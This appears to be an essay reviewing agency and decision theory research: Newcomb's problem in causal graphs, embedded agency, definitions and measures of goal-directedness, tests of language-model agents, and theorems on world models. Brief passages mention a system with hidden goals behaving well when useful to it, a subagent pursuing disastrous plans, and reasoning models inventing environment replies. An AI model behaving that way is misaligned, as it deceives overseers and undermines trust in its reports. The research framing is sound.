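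Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a predictor could be set up to reward any decision rule, including "pick the option that comes first in the alphabet". They consider a problem unfair if its rewards depend on how people decide, and they consider Newcomb's problem fair because its rewards depend only on what people will do. This defence doesn't easily fit Schwarz's father and son case, since nobody in the story rewards or punishes anyone.

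Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about instead of how they decide. A causal decision theorist who cares as much about her twin as about herself will cooperate with her twin in a prisoner's dilemma, but she will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### What a game graph leaves out

For Newcomb's problem, the definitions in *Discovering Agents* imply that a game graph can't keep the arrow from the player's rule to the predictor. This is an inference, as Kenton and colleagues don't state the result themselves.

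Suppose the predictor is a scanner with no goal of its own. An experimenter can test whether the arrow is terminal:

1. The experimenter makes the payment independent of the player's choice. The scanner still reads her rule and makes its prediction, so the arrow meets condition 1.
2. The experimenter makes the payment independent of the prediction. The scanner still reads her rule, so its mechanism still responds and the arrow fails condition 2.

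The arrow from the player's rule to the predictor is therefore not terminal. Like the arrow in the kettle example, it enters a mechanism that has no incoming terminal arrow, so the round-trip theorem doesn't apply. Converting to a game graph and back restores the arrows from the other two mechanisms to the player's rule, but not this one. The resulting graph is the same as if a coin toss had decided what went in the box.

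The arrow remains if the predictor is an agent that wants to be right. We make the prediction a decision and add a utility node that rewards a correct prediction, so the predictor's best decision rule depends on the player's. In a Nash equilibrium, the player still takes both boxes and the predictor leaves the closed one empty. She would take one box under first-mover rationality, the standard under which both friends go to the new café.

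A card game in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure without an unusually good predictor. Alice draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff is set so that he does best by answering honestly. If Alice draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never showed a card, she would lose 25 cents every time. Never showing a card is not an equilibrium, because when she draws a low card she could gain by showing it that one time.

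A modeller can make taking one box optimal in a labelled diagram by moving the decision label from the choice to the rule. Both arrows from the rule are causal, and the maximum expected utility is 990,000. However, the diagram now describes someone who picks her rule before the predictor studies her, and a player already facing the boxes may feel that it is too late to do so.

The mechanised graph keeps the arrow, but it needs another variable for whether the predictor responds to the player. Suppose an experimenter orders the predictor to fill the closed box 99 per cent of the time for everyone, and tells the player this. A functional decision theorist will take both boxes. In the original problem she takes only one, although her closed box is also full with probability 0.99. The predictor's mechanism and the payoffs have the same values in both cases, so an equation that computes her decision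 rule from them alone cannot be right in both.

### An agent inside its world

Newcomb's problem is hard because something outside the player computes what she will do. *Embedded Agency* treats this as one consequence of an agent being part of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change. Unlike Emmy, Alexei acts only through a controller, sees only what is on a screen, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about his own brain.

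The three kinds of model represent her situation to different degrees:

| Emmy | Labelled diagram | Mechanised graph | Cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| has no clean boundary with the world | no, since the decision node is a boundary | partly, since other mechanisms can respond to her rule | partly, since her action is inside the model she reads |
| has models smaller than the world | no, since the best policy uses the whole diagram | only as missing arrows into her rule | yes, if her model is separate and simpler |
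| reasons about herself | no, since her choice has no probability | her rule is a variable, but she need not know the graph | yes, but her model must then contain itself |
| is made of parts | only as separate nodes with their own labels | yes, if a detailed graph matches a simple one | yes, since the cloud exists only in the simple graph |

None of them explains what "if I did this" means for an agent that can predict its own actions. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a program that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. It would therefore take the $5 if it proved the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

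Suppose the program could prove this sentence. It would then take the $5 and get $5. Because it would not take the $10, the "if" statement about taking the $10 would also be true, since in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true. The whole sentence would therefore be true. So the program can prove that the sentence is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is then provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

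Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 can't condition on taking it, because that would mean dividing by a probability of zero.

Small models make learning difficult. A standard Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that don't fit what it sees. If the real world isn't on the list, the learner can still predict nearly as well as the best entry, but its beliefs may swing back and forth forever and its conclusions about causes may be wrong. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, avoids much of this by considering every environment that a program could generate. But no program can compute AIXI, so AIXI is not part of any environment it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI's supposed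 failures as an embedded agent occur, mainly for a version that also predicts its own actions.

An agent that models itself can also make its own model false. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who maps the final route of an unfinished road while the builders, who can see the map, build to prove it wrong. Game theory handles such conflicts by letting players randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach divides the world into agents and everything else, which they consider almost as bad as putting the agent outside the world. Multi-agent influence diagrams make the same division, and so do the diagrams of the robot that can alter its reward.

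Parts of an agent can also acquire their own goals. An agent that wants to save the world might create a helper that only tries to make money, and the helper might propose profitable but disastrous plans. A wide enough search for good plans could produce such a helper by accident. A causal model can include the helper if the modeller knows about it, but its variables are fixed in advance, so it can't represent the appearance of an agent that the modeller didn't foresee.

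### When a drawn boundary is good enough

The boundary around a decision node is physically inaccurate, but it makes the choice between the two notes easy. An intervention on the choice has a definite result even if the agent is certain to do something else, and a decision node has no probability attached, so there is no risk of dividing by zero. People seem to rely on a similar separation. Someone who picks up the $10 note thinks about what she could buy with each note, not about what taking the smaller one would imply about her.

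The boundary changes nothing if the player's rule affects the world only through her action and nothing else makes the action a sign of the outcome. Conditioning and intervening then give the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the three theories agree when an action correlates only with events it causes. The umbrella owner meets this condition because the rain doesn't depend on her rule and, once she has heard the forecast, her choice gives her no further evidence about the weather.

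*Embedded Agency* defends idealised models in general through an exchange between a theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody could ever run the theorist's abstract model, and the theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist but add that an idealisation can leave out what one wants to understand. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) similarly concedes that treating the agent's action as a single indivisible node in a causal graph may be a fine practical shortcut, but may not identify the best action.

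How often the shortcut fails depends on the decision maker. Schwarz thinks that people practically never face anything like Newcomb's problem. MacDermott and colleagues agree that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, but they expect AI systems to meet both, because others can copy or inspect a system's code. A modeller should check whether anything else in the graph responds to such a system's decision rule before trusting a labelled diagram of it.

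## A thermostat and a trained policy: where the adaptation takes place

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. When the room falls to 18 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switches it on above 20 degrees.

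The installed thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the finished policy generally isn't, because nothing changes it after training. For example, a program that learned to go right in the mouse's three squares will keep going right if the cheese moves after training, until its developers retrain it.

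Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient. They defend it on the ground that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This explains well why thermostats suit their heaters, but it doesn't help a tenant predict what the thermostat on the wall will do tonight, because its designers are no longer involved.

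In a mechanised graph, whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether an arrow runs from the heater's mechanism to the thermostat's rule. An experimenter will find this arrow if they reverse the heater before the design work begins and tell the designers, but not if they reverse it after installation. Both graphs are correct, so a claim that something is an agent is incomplete unless it specifies who can respond to a change and how long they have.

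### Adapting without changing the rule

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, using interventions on different timescales. Someone who feels chilly can fetch a coat within a minute, but a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. They borrow a scale from Dennett that ranks agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They put language models at the top because these models learn a lot from people during training and can learn some things from a prompt.

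This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion about finished policies. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. Yet if a user writes that the cheese has moved, the model may well change its advice to the mouse.

Suppose developers train a simpler program with the cheese sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and let it detect the smell. It learns to go towards the smell. This rule doesn't change after training, but the program still goes left when the cheese is on the left. If the modeller's graph has a node for the smell, with an arrow to the program's direction, the rule is the same wherever the cheese tends to be. No arrow therefore connects the mechanisms, and the program isn't an agent in that graph.

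A modeller who leaves the smell out of the model will see the program go left more often when the cheese is usually on the left, and draw an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the program's. But this arrow isn't terminal. If the experimenter moves the program's mouse to a random square whichever way it goes, the program still follows the smell, although its direction no longer matters. An adaptive mouse that breaks ties in a fixed way would then stop responding to the cheese.

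A language model could pass this test, because a user can also tell it that its choice makes no difference. It can play many rounds within one conversation. If its choices in round ten depend on the results of the first nine, we can treat the conversation as a repeated game in which its later choices adapt although its weights don't change. The verdict on trained policies is qualified with "generally", which allows for this case. The rule that maps the whole conversation to the next word stays fixed, but such a rule can itself be a way of learning.

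### What counts as a policy

Ryan Carey objects that a physical system doesn't come divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms, and his objection is strongest in cases like these. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, he asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle would have to be. An action can't influence its own causes, so whatever makes the ant fight can at most represent the effects of fighting. Carey thinks the clear definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

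Tom Everitt replied that evolution in other surroundings would have given people other reflexes. He therefore sees a reflex as "an agentic decision by evolution", just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same of the ant. He also hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, though he described his thoughts on this as half-developed. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

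Inherited agency is a broad category. The length of a hammer's handle suits human arms and would be different if our arms were a different length, so a hammer together with its makers also counts as an agent. Proper agency is a more useful notion because it separates systems that will adapt to a surprise from those that someone will have to replace. But it requires a boundary around the system, and Carey argued that physics doesn't determine one.

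Another commenter went further and argued that a mechanism nobody can change directly exists only in the modeller's imagination. In the mouse example, the commenter would place all three mechanisms in the mouse's brain, with arrows running into them from the ordinary variables, because the mouse learns how the world works by watching it. This goes too far for the ice, since an experimenter can put salt on it whether or not anyone has a belief about it. But it is right about the mouse, which can respond to the salt only through something it has learned. The mechanised graph has a single arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule and leaves out this learning.

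MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. A modeller can draw the cheese's position either as an ordinary variable that affects the mouse's movement or as a mechanism, with the same causal structure. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only if the position is drawn as a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues therefore look for a definition that works in an ordinary causal graph.

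### Judging by behaviour alone

One such approach ignores how a system came about and asks which description best predicts what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent pursues a goal, perhaps with some mistakes. They give each kind a prior probability of one half, so that

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

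where A is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all the agents they consider, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and D is the same for devices.

In one test, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions assume that it chooses each move from its previous move and whatever is directly in front of it, while the agent descriptions assume that it is heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, its path is about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The path is still far more probable under the agent descriptions when the triangle takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle runs in circles, its path is more than 200 million times as probable under the device descriptions.

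On Orseau and colleagues' approach, the thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is clearly an agent, because although it only maps board positions to moves, saying that it tries to win is far shorter than listing its weights. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained network is generally not an agent. If the rules of Go changed so that the smaller territory won, AlphaGo's network would go on surrounding territory. Orseau and colleagues' description of it as trying to win would fit well for as long as the rules stayed the same.

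MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between agent and device with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They start with a suspected goal, written as a utility function. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, these policies choose action a with a probability proportional to

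exp(β × expected utility of a).

At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the best one. The score measures how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the real behaviour than random guessing does:

score = max over β of E[log P_β(action) − log(1/number of actions)],

where the average is over what the system actually does.

In this example, the mouse can see the cheese and has utility 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. If it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best fit is β = log 2, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is log ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

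| Probability of going towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always flees from the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, and β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

Their measure scores goal-directedness by how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a goal. They computed it for an agent on a grid with a cliff, and the score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. For an agent that always moved optimally, the score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it covered two to four squares. More policies do well when the goal is large, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

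Unlike terminal edges, the measure can't separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some variables carry all of a decision's influence on a target, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. The mouse on the ice therefore scores at least as highly for reaching the right-hand square as for getting the cheese. The lottery experiment, in which the mouse gets cheese wherever it ends up, would distinguish the two.

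A frozen policy shows a more serious limit of the measure. While the cheese is usually on the right, the program that always goes right scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that would adapt if that changed. The rock that happens to block a pipe also gets the highest score possible for its number of options, if those options are the sizes it could have had and its actual size is the only best one. MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure describes behaviour only in the circumstances where someone observed it, and they suggest computing the measure under interventions as well. We would then have to ask again which changes the system has a chance to learn about.

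The choice of variables matters here too. Any policy that doesn't randomise is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, given enough freedom in choosing the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

### Tests on language models

A low score can also mean that a system tried and failed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

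goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, so measuring repeatedly helps. The researchers estimate what a model could achieve by first asking it only to estimate a block's height, then simulating a builder that makes errors of the same size. With four blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average and the tallest two make one of 17 cm. If a model's own accuracy would allow 16.8 cm and it builds 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is its gain over the random average divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

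The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most weren't fully goal-directed. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The results are a poor guide to current systems because they date from March and April 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. But they illustrate a problem for decision labels, since a diagram in which a model maximises the tower's height would predict more measuring than these models did.

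A more recent test comes closer to moving the cheese. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, text maps of 300 grids that varied in size and number of walls, and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. A smaller share of its moves were optimal on larger and more obstructed grids. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start with the goal. The model's weights were the same throughout, so it was responding to the map in its prompt.

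Following a map is no more than the smell-following program does. Other grids in the same study contained a key, and removing the key's purpose resembles the experiments that separate ends from means:

| Grid | Picks up the key | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| the key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| the key is there but the door is gone | 17% | 98.9% |
| two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |

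The model mostly stopped collecting the key when the key had no use, as a system would if it treated the key only as a means. But in the grid without a door, 75 per cent of its wrong moves were still towards the key. On the two-path grid without any key, it reached the goal in 75.5 per cent of runs, and a gap of about four runs in a hundred is too small to prove much. The model may have a weak goal of getting keys, or a habit learned from text in which keys are usually worth having. To tell these apart, the experimenters would have to change what keys do and say so in the prompt.

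Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't settle such questions, partly because a system with other goals may behave well when that is useful to it. So they also trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it.

### Does adapting require a model?

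In Wentworth's cloud picture, an agent adapts because it uses a model of the world. A stronger claim is that nothing could adapt well without such a model. MacDermott and colleagues announced a result of this kind in their post, and Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published a proof in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024).

Their theorem concerns a single decision that affects nothing except the utility, as with the umbrella. The agent is told about changes to its environment, which can fix a variable, alter its values or apply several such changes at random. It must respond to each with a policy whose regret, the shortfall from the best possible expected utility, is at most δ. The theorem also requires that no single decision is best under all the changes. If δ = 0, then for almost all probabilities an observer can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of everything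 upstream of the utility from the agent's choices alone. If δ is small but nonzero, the observer gets an approximate model that may lack some arrows, with errors that grow in proportion to δ.

The umbrella example illustrates the main steps of the proof. Suppose the owner has no forecast, and an observer knows her utilities but not that the probability of rain is 0.3. The observer tells her that a machine will leave the weather alone with probability q and otherwise keep the day dry. Rain now has probability 0.3q, and she should carry the umbrella only if this is above 2/9. As the observer raises q from zero, she switches from leaving the umbrella to carrying it at about q = 0.74. The observer can then divide 2/9 by 0.74 to recover the probability of rain, 0.3.

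If her choice may fall short of the best one by up to 1, she can switch a little early or late, anywhere between q = 0.70 and q = 0.78. The observer's estimate then lies between 0.29 and 0.32.

The direction of an arrow in her model also affects her choices. Suppose she has the forecast again and learns that someone has fixed it at "dry". If her model has an arrow from rain to the forecast, she knows that rain still has probability 0.3 and carries the umbrella, for an expected utility of 77. If the arrow runs the other way, she thinks rain has become unlikely and leaves the umbrella behind, for an expected utility of only 70. On ordinary days, both models lead to the same choices and an expected utility of 84. She needs the correct arrow only if she has to respond well to tampering, and even then an agent with an allowed regret of 7 could have it backwards.

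*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act over many steps. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world, and that the world has finitely many states, each reachable from any other. An observer gives the agent goals that combine up to n steps, and the agent's probability of reaching each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The observer can then estimate the probability of every transition between states, and for a fixed δ the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

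The proof uses goals that let the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a mouse slips a quarter of the time and will make 20 attempts to cross the ice. Its first move shows whether it is betting on at most k slips or on more than k. The probability of more than four slips is 0.59, and the probability of at most five is 0.62. A mouse that always picks the likelier bet therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 4 and "at most k" when k is 5, and the observer concludes that it slips about 5 times in 20. With a single attempt, its choice would reveal only that slipping is less likely than not. Richens and colleagues also prove that their conclusion fails for agents that look only one step ahead.

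### Where the model is

Both theorems are about what an observer can recover from an agent's choices, which is a weaker claim than the cloud picture. An agent could pass every test with an enormous table that lists the right response to each change, as a table could list the toddler's response to each belief about the button. The table would contain the information about the world, but the agent wouldn't consult a model. A table of that size is hardly practical, so a compact system that adapts this widely probably works out its responses from something smaller, but that is a plausible guess about efficiency and not part of either theorem. Researchers can look for a model inside the system directly with probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, although a map that they can read isn't necessarily one that the system uses.

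The conditions are also hard to meet. The language models in the block-building tests performed below their abilities even with five or fewer blocks, and few animals would respond almost perfectly to every change an experimenter could describe. If a system has larger regret, the model that can be recovered from it may be too vague to be informative.

A thermostat's designers could adapt to the reversed heater without understanding it, by trying several thermostats and keeping the one that holds the room at 20 degrees. Reinforcement learning can also find a new policy by trial and error. In both cases, the information comes from testing in the changed environment. An observer could still recover the probabilities from the combined system's correct responses to every change, but those probabilities may have been properties of the heater that the system never modeled. The theorems are most informative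 about a model inside the agent when the agent has only a description of the change and must respond without practice. This can be true of a language model with fixed weights, but not of a training process with unlimited trials.

Neither theorem requires the agent to appear in its own model. The first recovers the variables that the umbrella owner's decision depends on, but not her decision rule. The second recovers what each action leads to, but leaves open which action the agent chooses. Wentworth's investor, by contrast, is part of the model she reads. Both theorems cover only environments that respond, if at all, to what the agent does. They don't cover a predictor that responds to the agent's decision rule, so an agent could meet all the theorems' conditions without knowing that Newcomb's predictor had studied it.
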